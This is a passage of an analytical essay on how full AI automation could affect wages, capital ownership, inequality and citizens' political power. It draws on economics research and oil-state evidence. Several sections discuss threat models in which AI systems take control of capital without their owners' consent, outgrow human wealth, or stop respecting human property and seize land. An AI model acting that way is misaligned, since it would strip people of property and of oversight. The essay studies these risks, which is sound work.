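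Labour's eventual share of income depends on what happens to the last few tasks. In the private-business case, if people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, nearly all income eventually goes to labour. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, labour keeps a little over 60 percent of income. If machines learn every task, labour's share falls to zero. Growth is almost the same on all three paths for the first 75 years, so people could tell little from growth statistics about which path they were on.

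The recovery ends when machines can do the last essential task. Until then, every improvement in machines makes human work more valuable because it becomes relatively scarcer. Afterwards, the owners of machines can expand every task at once, and a person's work is worth only as much as the compute it saves.

Even if one essential task stayed human forever, most people might gain little from it. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs somebody to press the on-switch every morning. Nothing works without that person, but the economy has no use for a second one, and if everyone competes for the job, its pay could fall below what a worker needs to live. An essential task supports a large workforce only if the economy needs more of that work as it grows. Nursing might meet that condition, but providing one legally required signature on each company's accounts probably wouldn't.

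Physical equipment, rather than people, could also become the scarce input. Growiec and colleagues expect compute and robots to be the slowest-growing necessary inputs once AI can do all the thinking, so their owners would collect the income that goes to weak links. They add that manual workers might do well for a while if robots are scarce, since manual work may take longer to automate than mental work.

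### Wanting a person to do the work

Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some kinds of work for decades. Their examples include professional sport, running a kindergarten, delicate business negotiations, rewiring a building during a renovation, and caring at night for a confused old person who has dementia. Rewiring is on the list because it is hard for machines, so it would come off the list if robots became good enough. Better robots might not affect professional sport, since people still watch sprinting even though cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century.

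A customer prefers human work, in the strict sense, if she would choose it over a machine's work that was just as good in every other way. A patient who avoids an AI therapist because it gives bad advice is responding to a gap in quality, and a better AI could win her over. If she would still rather see a person after the AI had become better at making her well, she values the human involvement itself. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas used the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved. *What will remain for people to do* lists such "preference limits" among the reasons paid work would survive even if machines could do everything.

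Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI with the skills of the world's best therapists and with perfect knowledge of its patient, which never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether anybody would really insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse the best medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it.

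Most parents clearly wouldn't. But in these examples people mainly want a result, such as relief from anxiety or a healthy child, so a large enough gain in quality should persuade them. His reply is much weaker where the person is part of what the customer is buying. A grandmother who wants to hear her grandson play the piano, for example, won't accept a concert pianist or a machine instead.

In Restrepo's model, a customer's need for a human touch makes a job more expensive to automate, but not impossible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports that Restrepo expects hospitality and live performance to stay largely human for this reason. The cap described earlier would then apply to these workers' pay. If no amount of compute would satisfy the customer, the cap would not apply, and musicians could earn more as their audiences got richer, however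 cheap machine-made music became.

### The case that demand will move towards people

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that much of the economy could shift toward work that stays with people. Around 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. As machines took over farm work, people spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on other things, and workers moved to the industries where spending grew. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, Imas expects people to spend more on teachers, carers, guides, restaurants and craft work.

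The argument depends on what people buy as they get richer. Imas cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors and changes in relative prices explain the rest. He also notes that the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and that the gap was much larger for education, entertainment and eating out.

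But past spending can't show that people wanted humans for their own sake. Rich families have always hired human tutors because no machine could teach their children properly. If an AI taught better, they might switch to it and stop paying teachers. Live music seems a better example, since recordings are cheap and excellent. In a podcast from the think tank EIG (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek points out that people still pay to hear live bands, including some terrible ones in dive bars. But the musicians aren't the only difference between a concert and a recording, since a concert also has a crowd, a loud sound system and a bar.

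Imas opens with Starbucks, which tried to save money through automation, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said customers stayed longer because of ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes on cups. Only the notes need a person. The decision to hire is stronger evidence than his explanation, but it might mean only that the machines weren't good enough at serving coffee.

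Imas accepts that labour's share of income may well fall, and claims only that human-centred work will remain a substantial part of the economy. He thinks his argument fits rich countries best, because poorer countries depend heavily on making standard goods for export.

### Whether people will pay for it

Korinek and Juelfs are more doubtful. They use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that survive only because customers want a human, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs will last only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people, and have enough money to pay them.

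People may already be unable to tell human work from AI work without a label. For experiments at Columbia Business School, researchers collected 14 little-known pictures by painters including Gauguin and Warhol, and 14 AI-generated ones in similar styles. In a pretest, people generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that a robot priest might even make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. Trustworthy labels could solve this problem for paintings, and meeting the priest in person would solve it until robots could physically pass for people. But where customers can't check, sellers would have a strong incentive to lie, because an AI product passed off as human work could sell at the human price and cost almost nothing to make.

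Whether a label changes what people pay is less clear. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 participants the same short story, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Participants rated the story, and the researchers then measured how much money or effort they would give up to finish reading it. Readers rated the story lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the study found no difference in how long they spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish. People can sincerely say they prefer human writing and still not pay extra for it. But these readers had no connection to the author, and the result might have been different for a story by a favourite novelist.

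Imas's own experiments suggest the opposite, though they measure something slightly different. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44 percent to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated print.

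Imas takes this as evidence that AI makes an object feel reproducible even when only one copy exists. That seems right, but the figures measure what people will pay for exclusivity, which a company selling AI art can also offer. The company would get a boost almost half as large in percentage terms as for human-made art, without having to pay an artist. None of these experiments covers nurses, teachers or childcare workers, who far outnumber artists.

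A preference for people may also weaken when human work does more harm than a machine's would. Korinek and Juelfs note that well-designed artificial judges could be more accurate and more humane than human ones, and that driverless cars could eventually kill far fewer people than human drivers do. A defendant who would rather face a human judge might change her mind if the machine sent fewer innocent people to prison. People may be most loyal to human work when mediocre quality hurts nobody, as with a band playing in a bar.

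Even a strong preference for human work might support only a few people. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) thinks that writers and philosophers will compete with AI by offering what a machine can't, such as personality, charisma and a life story. He says he has made about two and a half times as many appearances in person since GPT-4 came out. But he expects fewer people to succeed as intellectuals, and each of them to matter more. Ozimek's example of dive bars suggests that live music, at least, can support many ordinary performers as well as stars. Cowen's prediction seems more likely to hold for work that one person can sell to millions than for work that, like live music, has to be done in person.

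### Customers with money

The remaining condition is the hardest to meet if ownership is very unequal. Consider a town of 1,000 people where ten own all the land and machines. The other 990 each need $10,000 a year for machine-made food and housing, or $9.9 million in total. They can pay each other for singing, haircuts and teaching, but that only moves money around among themselves. To buy food and housing, they have to earn $9.9 million a year from the owners or get it some other way. Earning it would require each owner to spend $990,000 a year on human services. If one owner preferred robots and spent nothing, the 990 would be short by the amount that 99 of them need to live.

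The size of the relational sector therefore matters less than who pays for it. A thousand people who each owned a share of the machines could employ one another and still afford to eat. If ten of them owned all the machines, the other 990 would depend on what those ten wanted to buy. And if some of the income goes to autonomous AI systems, as in one of the cases that Growiec and colleagues consider, those systems may spend none of it on human music.

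A growing economy doesn't guarantee that people without capital will have money to spend on each other's work. Korinek and Juelfs call it a fallacy to think that it must because companies need customers. Those customers need not be people. Machines could produce goods for other machines, with factories making chips for data centres that design more factories. People who do buy could pay with rents, dividends or government benefits instead of wages.

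### What the evidence shows so far

In the past, people have been good at finding new kinds of work. Korinek and Juelfs cite research by David Autor and colleagues showing that 63.5 percent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Automation of physical work moved people into offices, and automation of routine office work moved them into more varied jobs, but each time they moved to work that machines couldn't yet do. This history is reassuring if AI replaces only some skills, but we can learn little from it about AI that could learn the new jobs too.

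Data on recent AI are even harder to interpret. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* advises treating even the most robust findings with scepticism. Companies have only recently started using current language models, and lasting effects would probably take years to appear in figures for employment, output or productivity. The technology also changes quickly, so a careful study of last year's models may describe tools that workers no longer use.

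A lack of mass unemployment is therefore weak evidence that people will always have work. We would expect it if AI were a modest technology, but also if AI were steadily removing weak links and a few important ones remained. Early job losses would be just as ambiguous, because they could mark the start of full automation or come from the kind of partial automation that has so far left people with other work to do.

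Data centre construction is a small example of what a weak link is worth. Lichtenberg reports that construction workers on these projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than on other sites, and that some electricians make $260,000. The companies building AI have plenty of money and can't yet get machines to do the wiring, so electricians can charge a lot for it, though a shortage of electricians in any building boom would also raise their pay. If robots learn to wire a data centre, the AI companies will have strong reason to use them.

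## Whether people can live well as owners

People who can't live on wages might live on income from owning the machines. Humans own nearly all the world's capital today, and the law doesn't let an AI system own property in its own name. If nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, and that income grows enormously, people could live very well on the dividends, like the heir in the opening table.

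This argument depends on who the owners are, whether their income keeps growing, and whether the law still protects their property once machines run the economy.

### Who owns the capital

Humans own the capital, but some people own most of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives figures for American households' holdings of publicly traded shares in 2023.

| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
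|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

On average, a household in the top group owns about 2,700 times as much stock as one in the bottom half. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from shares and nobody's holdings changed, the poorer half would get $1 of every $100. Suppose they get $10 of every $100 now, mostly in wages. The economy would have to grow tenfold for them to be as well off as they are now.

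Many of these people own a home, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half. But Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is one of the worst things to own during a leap in automation, because it contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Land might eventually become valuable, but a typical house comes with very little of it. The $411,000 price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

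Fast growth helps people with small savings only if they can leave the money invested. At 10 percent a year, $50,000 grows to about $540,000 in 25 years. But if its owner loses her job and has to take out $20,000 at the end of each year, she has $350 left after three years.

History gives little reason to expect ownership to spread far enough by itself. In *Where Is the Middle Class?*, Cummins (2021) studied every English death and probate record from 1892 to 1992. The richest 1 percent's share of wealth fell from 73 to 20 percent over that century, but the median person died with almost nothing throughout. Most people could live without wealth because they had wages or a pension.

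Ownership is also a problem between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop when machines no longer need workers. A country that started with a tenth of another's capital per person would then stay about ten times poorer. Oil and minerals would help some countries, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf for its energy. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources.

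### Whether the gap would keep widening

Trammell and Patel's larger claim is that inequality would keep growing. They take the mechanism from the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless wars or redistribution interrupt it. Most economists thought he had overlooked the correction described earlier, in which returns on machines fall as they multiply and wages rise. Trammell and Patel agree with the critics about the past, but they expect the correction to disappear once machines can do every job.

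If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the real outcome to be worse because savings rates and returns will differ. The fastest-growing companies are often private, so ordinary savers can't buy their shares, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. People who take too little investment risk also fall behind, while those who take too much go bust, so over long periods wealth collects with those who come closest to the right balance.

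Today, a young person whose parents gambled away the family's savings can get a job and build up new ones. Without wages, ownership would be a fragile basis for welfare, because a family that lost its capital through one bad decision could probably never recover, and its children would start with nothing as well.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), from the newsletter Economic Forces, objects that capital's share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100 percent. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, after depreciation, in return for putting off spending, and they stop adding to the stock of capital if they get less. Fast progress raises the return they need before depreciation because it makes machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips depreciate by 30 percent a year, so an investor who wants 4 percent would need to collect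 34 percent of the chips' value in annual rent. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60, 70 or 80 percent.

This is a good reply to the prediction that labour's share will fall to zero, but it does little for people without capital. If capital took 80 percent of income and people owned it as unequally as they now own stock, the poorer half would depend on their part of the remaining 20 percent. Economic Forces also goes too far in treating labour as worthless whenever machines can substitute for it perfectly. In Restrepo's model, machines can perfectly substitute for labour, but a worker still earns the value of the compute her work saves.

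Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* asks why anyone would need to own the robots if robots could satisfy every material desire. But even if a robot can grow enough food for everyone, its owner decides whom it feeds. In *Dos Capital*, another reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that however far prices fall, people with no wages and no capital will starve unless somebody gives them something. He is much less worried about inequality among people who have enough. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies.

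Mowshowitz seems right that such a rich economy could support everyone with a very small tax, if a government could still collect it. He also accepts that people have good reason to fear extreme wealth because it turns into power.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

Even if people start with plenty of capital, machines' capital could grow faster than theirs. Suppose people own half of all capital, and AI-run firms with no human shareholders own the other half. All capital returns 10 percent a year. People spend 3 percentage points of that and reinvest the other 7, while the firms reinvest everything.

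| Year | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start | Firms' wealth, as a multiple of the start | Human share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 5 | 11 | 33% |
| 50 | 29 | 117 | 20% |
| 100 | 868 | 13,781 | 6% |

Human spending grows as fast as human wealth, so after a century people can spend 868 times as much as at the start. If they only want things that machines can make in any quantity, their falling share doesn't harm them.

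Owners whose wealth grows more slowly than total wealth are harmed when they have to bid for something scarce. Suppose the amount of land is fixed and its price rises in line with total wealth. After 50 years, land costs 73 times as much, but these owners are only 29 times as rich, so the same fraction of their wealth buys 60 percent less land. After a century, it buys 88 percent less. The same would happen with energy if its supply couldn't keep up with demand.

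The falling share would also cost people influence, since by year 100 the firms could outspend them sixteen to one.

People could slow this decline by saving more. If they kept their spending at its original level, their share would never fall below 41 percent. But they would then live no better than when they started, despite owning a fortune.

The assumption that the firms have no human shareholders matters more than the savings rate. If people owned all the shares, they would own everything the firms reinvested, and the human share would stay at 100 percent. Growiec and colleagues describe how AI might come to control capital for itself. Managers under pressure from competitors could hand over decisions until the AI was managing its own earnings, or the AI could take control without their consent. It might have legal personhood, act through people it controlled, or operate illegally.

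As long as such systems respect human ownership, the result is what Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy, in which people and AI accumulate capital side by side. Leaving out taxes, people's income from capital is

(1 − ζ)rK

where K is all physical capital, r is the return on it, and ζ is the fraction that AI owns. As ζ approaches one, the human share disappears, but human income still rises if K grows faster than 1 − ζ shrinks. In the example, 1 − ζ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over 50 years while K grows 73-fold, which is why people end up 29 times richer.

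Growiec and colleagues expect people to do worse than this. In their dual economy, people combine their own capital with human work and perhaps some AI tools. This human part stays relatively stagnant, while AI captures all the gains from faster growth. If human capital returned only 5 percent a year and people still spent 3 points of it, they would be just 2.7 times richer after 50 years and would own 2 percent of all capital. They would therefore need to be able to invest in the AI economy, since living beside it would bring them little. (Growiec and colleagues do think that inequality among people might fall again after an initial rise.)

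The two economies would also share a planet, and Growiec and colleagues warn that they could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that AI might then stop respecting human property. If it did, it would decide human incomes, which could be zero.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Owning most of an economy before a technological revolution doesn't guarantee owning most of it afterwards. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, Europe's landed aristocrats held much of the continent's wealth and dominated its politics. Factories and railways needed huge investments, which should have favoured people who already had capital. Yet manufacturers and financiers, some of whom had started with very little, overtook the aristocrats. Sceptics of the owner argument think today's owners of capital could lose their position to AI in the same way.

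Part of the trouble was that capital changed form. Landlords who knew what a field would yield were poor judges of steel mills, and much of the growth took place in new firms that expanded out of their own profits and so had little need of landlords' money. Today's investor could buy an index fund, but it would mostly hold established companies and miss the private ones. Even small annual losses add up. If newcomers take 1 percent of the existing owners' share every year, the owners keep 61 percent of their original share after 50 years and 37 percent after a century.

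*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records to track how much British hereditary peers left when they died. Their average wealth held up throughout the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people's, although historians had partly blamed the peers' decline on the depression, when cheap imports pushed down farm rents. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. An article about the research in The Conversation reports that peers' mean wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million. It returned to Victorian levels in the 1980s after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to the rest of the country.

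That timing counts against the idea that industrialisation itself ruined the aristocracy, because Britain had by then been industrial for more than a century. Attachment to land doesn't explain the decline either. Businessmen who became peers started out much richer than the old landed families, but the difference disappeared over time. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* puts more weight on post-war politics and taxation. However, the data exclude land and money tied up in family settlements, and Cummins has estimated that hidden wealth accounts for 20 to 32 percent of the apparent decline among the richest Britons up to 1992.

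The British case is fairly encouraging on welfare. The average peer still inherited enough never to need a job, and his grandchildren had better medicine, including antibiotics. But he was lucky to live in Britain, since Russian nobles lost their estates in the revolution of 1917. In both countries, the greatest danger to the owners came from a state they no longer controlled. People living on dividends from machines could face the same danger even if their investments did well.

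The comparison with the aristocracy is much weaker if AI remains obedient than if it accumulates wealth for itself. The industrialists wanted fortunes of their own. If they had cared only about enriching the aristocrats, the aristocrats would have owned the steel mills too. AI that faithfully served its owners would likewise acquire each new form of capital for them as it appeared. Humanity as a whole would then keep the wealth, though perhaps only the few people at the top of Trammell and Patel's distribution would own it.

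### Whether AI would respect human property

Robin Hanson, whose model predicted starvation wages, is more hopeful about property. He has argued that AI systems would need law to trade with one another, and that people living under the same law would share its protection. An AI that lends money to another needs a court that will make the borrower repay. If courts let stronger AIs rob humans, an AI might reasonably doubt that they would protect it from newer models. Pensioners have a similar protection now. Younger people could outvote them and take their savings, but doing so would weaken rules that the young will need when they are old.

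On this view, people don't need AI to love them, only to want reliable contracts. *Dos Capital* mentions a related proposal by Guive Assadi to give AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz replies that AI systems would then end up with all the capital, even if they never stole any. His reply shows that secure property rights wouldn't guarantee people a stable share of capital.

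He also thinks that AI systems could agree to take human property while still respecting each other's, as people have often done to wealthy groups without power. Henry VIII's seizure of the English monasteries' land between 1536 and 1541 supports this view. Property law survived for the lay landowners, many of whom bought the land from the king. A legal system can make an exception for one group if everyone else can see where the exception ends, and the line between people and machines would be easy to see.

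Taking human property without hurting AI systems would be harder if their finances were entangled with people's. If people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and owed each other money, cancelling the human claims would disrupt the finances of many AI systems, and some of them would object. In a dual economy, where each side mostly used its own capital, hardly any AI systems would have a reason to object.

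People might also be safer as their share of wealth shrank. In year 100 of the earlier example, seizing everything people owned would make the firms only about 6 percent richer, less than they earn in a year, which might not be worth the disruption. But people could own a small part of all wealth and still occupy much of the Earth's surface. If AI could use that land for solar panels or data centres, the incentive to seize it would depend more on the site's value than on the owner's share of total capital.

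Hanson's argument also assumes that AI systems need courts. They might instead enforce agreements among themselves in ways that people had no part in, such as inspecting each other's code. Hanson therefore gives a good reason why AI might want some system of property, but not why it would have to be ours. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *Dos Capital* quotes, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Stratechery likewise finds it implausible that AI could do everything and still obey the property laws of 2025.

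### Owning what one cannot understand

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) describes how people could lose out even without theft. Minds far more capable than ours replace ordinary markets with a system called Economics 2.0. People can't take part in it unless they alter their minds so much that they would barely be human. Those who stay as they are end up as refugees in the outer solar system, while the new economy dismantles the inner planets to build computers.

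Even if the law in such a world still protected all human property, an owner could lose wealth through trades she agreed to. She would have to decide whether to swap shares in one company she couldn't understand for shares in another. If she made ten trades a year and each cost her 1 percent of her wealth, she would lose her entire 10 percent return and end the year slightly poorer, before spending anything.

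People can sometimes invest well without understanding what they own. Most people who own index funds today couldn't explain what many of the companies do, but they pay the same price for a share as the experts, and competition among the experts keeps that price reasonable. This would still work in an AI economy if companies sold standard shares to everyone on the same terms. It would fail if the best opportunities were private or each deal was too complicated to compare with others. Trammell and Patel think investment is already moving in that direction.

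An owner could also hire an AI to trade for her. Trammell and Patel assume that everyone will eventually get the best AI advice their budget can buy. But she couldn't check the advice herself, so the value of her property would depend on the AI's loyalty. If she asked a second AI to check the first, she would have to trust that one instead.

A person who owns a house, a garden and some solar panels can live in the house, eat the vegetables and use the electricity without hiring an adviser or following the markets. Trammell and Patel are probably right that a cheap house is a poor way to share in the growth of an automated economy. But as long as nobody takes the land, such a house might still be the safest thing to own for someone who can't understand that economy.

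## Whether people keep political power when their work is not needed

Even people who live off their own gardens and solar panels depend on a government to stop others from taking that property. Several researchers argue that full automation would weaken this protection even if no AI ever rebelled. They think governments and firms treat people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and that institutions will serve people's interests less as machines fill those roles. The argument is about influence, but welfare could fall too, since people without influence can't stop a government from cutting their income.

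### What institutions need from people

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, suing and boycotting, but they also influence them without trying. A government that depends on income tax has reason to build schools and keep the courts honest, because educated people with secure property earn more and pay more tax. A company short of engineers has to pay them well, whether or not its owners care about their welfare. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

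| What people provide | What they can do if an institution mistreats them | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Strike or leave | AI and robots |
| Tax | Resist paying, or demand a say in return | Taxes on AI companies |
| Force, as soldiers and police | Refuse orders or back a rebellion | Autonomous weapons and surveillance |
| Administration, as officials and judges | Delay, leak, or apply a rule mercifully | Automated offices and courts |
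| Custom | Buy elsewhere | Sales to other companies, including AI-run ones |

People could lose the political influence their work gives them without anyone intending it. Suppose a city replaces its police officers with robots because robots cost less and don't take bribes. Crime falls, and most residents are pleased. But the robots do exactly what the city tells them, so residents have lost the protection of officers who might have refused an order to fire on a crowd.

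Competition pushes governments as well as firms to make such decisions. Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations can speed up the process. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, so employers have fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

They call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose their influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose communities have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that keep them alive.

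### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that government regulation would restrain AI companies that grew too powerful, or that public opinion would force governments to listen if they stopped, because both checks also rely on people being needed.

The argument also covers culture. Until now, every religion or ideology has needed people to believe and spread it, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could spread without human followers. The early example given is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because Sydney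 did little harm and people did most of the spreading.

Redistribution can make people less dependent on the labour market but more dependent on the state, at a time when the state has less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every adult $30,000 a year. The government would no longer need citizens' taxes, and they would depend on it for their income. A protester who annoyed a minister would risk her whole income, while the government would lose no revenue if she left the country. How much this matters depends on how easily the minister can stop the payments. A legal right to dividends would be harder to cancel than a grant that parliament renews every year.

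AI companies could use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so win rules that make them even richer.

### Who would hold power instead

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect states and AI companies to keep their power and lose interest in everyone else. They think such organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI brings in the money, investing in citizens no longer pays. Even a strong preference for human workers might not help. Parents may want human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Parents who could still vote might force it to fund them, so the argument also depends on whether people can still threaten the government's hold on power.

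Drago and Laine also think outsiders would lose their main route to power. Today, a talented person with no money can start a company or make a discovery that richer rivals can't match. If money could buy any amount of AI talent, her talent would give her no advantage, and whoever was rich and powerful when automation arrived might stay that way permanently.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* warns that people could lose their bargaining power through trade between AI-run companies. Suppose an AI-run mine sells ore to an AI-run smelter, which sells metal to an AI-run robot factory, which sells robots back to the mine. As long as one step in this loop needs people, such as repairing power lines, they can refuse to work until the companies agree to a demand, such as cleaner air. When machines take over the last such step, people have no work left to withhold.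 No single company would have caused this, so nobody in particular would be responsible for preventing it.

This leverage, like the pay for a weak link, could grow as automation spreads, because the last few line repairers could stop the whole loop. But only those repairers would hold it, and they might use it only to raise their own pay.

Carvalho expects a human elite to end up in control, so AI that obeyed its owners would make his scenario worse. He imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, hires cooks and gardeners with the proceeds, and pays tax at almost every step. If it converted the factory to make robots that cooked, built and farmed for it, there would be no sales or wages to tax, and the family would hardly need to deal with anyone else. Even a feudal lord lived among stewards, blacksmiths and butlers, and had obligations to them. Carvalho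 thinks an elite that neither needed nor met the public could let public education, health care and pensions lapse. His argument about tax is weakened by the fact that a government could tax the factory or the land instead, though it would still need the power to make the family pay.

Carvalho also thinks AI companies could gain a form of leverage similar to the strike, which has long been workers' strongest. A company whose AI ran another country's banks and hospitals could threaten to switch the AI off. This threat would be much weaker if AI became so cheap that anyone could run it, but Carvalho thinks elites would stop needing workers either way.

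### Countries that live on oil

All these accounts assume that people's political power depends at least partly on their usefulness. Oil-producing countries provide a test of this assumption, because a government that can sell oil needs less from its citizens. Political scientists call a country that relies mainly on such income a rentier state.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, even after allowing for other differences between the states. This association wasn't confined to the Middle East, and exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

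In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2009), Haber and Menaldo objected that such comparisons don't reveal causes, partly because they can make a long-standing difference between countries look like an effect of oil. Suppose one country discovers oil in 1950 and its neighbour never does, and each gets a democracy score from 0 to 10.

| | Score in 1930 | Score in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Country that finds oil | 2 | 3 |
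| Neighbour without oil | 7 | 8 |

The five-point gap in 1990 was just as wide before oil was discovered, and the oil country's score has risen as much as its neighbour's. Someone who looked only at 1990 could wrongly blame oil for the gap. To avoid this mistake, Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, using data that go back to 1800. They found that growing dependence on resources was not associated with weaker democracy or with less complete transitions to it. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, likewise found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three standard measures of democracy and rights.

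Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil may have done no harm to democracy before the 1970s but has clearly hindered transitions to it since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries gaining control of oil profits in the 1970s, when much of the money had been going to foreign companies. So much else changed in that decade that it is hard to be sure of the cause. But if they are right, oil hinders democracy when the profits go to the government, and a tax on AI that paid for everyone's basic income could have the same effect, because the government would no longer need to tax its citizens.

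The evidence that oil keeps dictators in office is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Treisman, in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, writes that even a large rise in mineral income has only a minor effect on the regime in a country that already has an oil industry. He thought fears for Russia's political future were exaggerated. Russia has since become far more authoritarian, but one country's history isn't enough to tell whether oil was the reason.

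Norway is the best-known example of a country that became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, before it found oil. Drago and Laine put its oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But only about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, so Norway's government still needs its taxpayers. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of revenue that other governments get from corporate taxes. It was 11.5 percent in the average rich country in 2022, and a steep rise would be a sign that governments were coming to depend on AI companies instead of citizens.

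Oil income can also improve welfare without giving people influence. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to whether rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would protect people after full automation, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones might not need to fear a revolt.

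Even the worst oil state needs soldiers, police officers and people to run the wells, so evidence from oil states can't show what a government would do if it needed nobody. That evidence probably understates the danger to people in autocracies, but it gives citizens of established democracies some reason for hope.

### Why elites shared the vote

Medieval lords needed their serfs' work but gave them almost no political say. Workers gained power later, when they could strike or threaten violence.

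The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered poor relief instead, but they could also have withdrawn it once the threat had passed. The vote was a more believable promise because it let people defend their gains later. Carvalho applies this argument to AI. Riots endangered elites and strikes stopped their factories, but neither would work if robots ran the factories and AI could detect a riot before it began.

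Other economists put more weight on disagreements within the elite. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many powerful people in Britain wanted to extend the vote because a larger electorate would push politicians to spend on public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few. On this account, people could keep some influence without being able to threaten anyone. Owners of AI, land and energy will not agree about everything, and some may want voters' support, though they would have reason to seek it only while elections still affected government decisions.

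Both theories explain why elites gave people the vote, but Carvalho has to explain why elites would take it away. In a very rich economy, keeping voters content might cost little, and abolishing elections could start a conflict. An elite that didn't need people's work might leave them alone, unless those people owned land it wanted or voted for taxes it disliked.

### Pensioners

Pensioners seem to show that people can have political power even when their work is not needed. Most do little or no paid work, and few could force concessions by striking or fighting. Yet politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners are numerous and often vote at higher rates than the young. If voting can protect pensioners, it might also protect everyone else after full automation.

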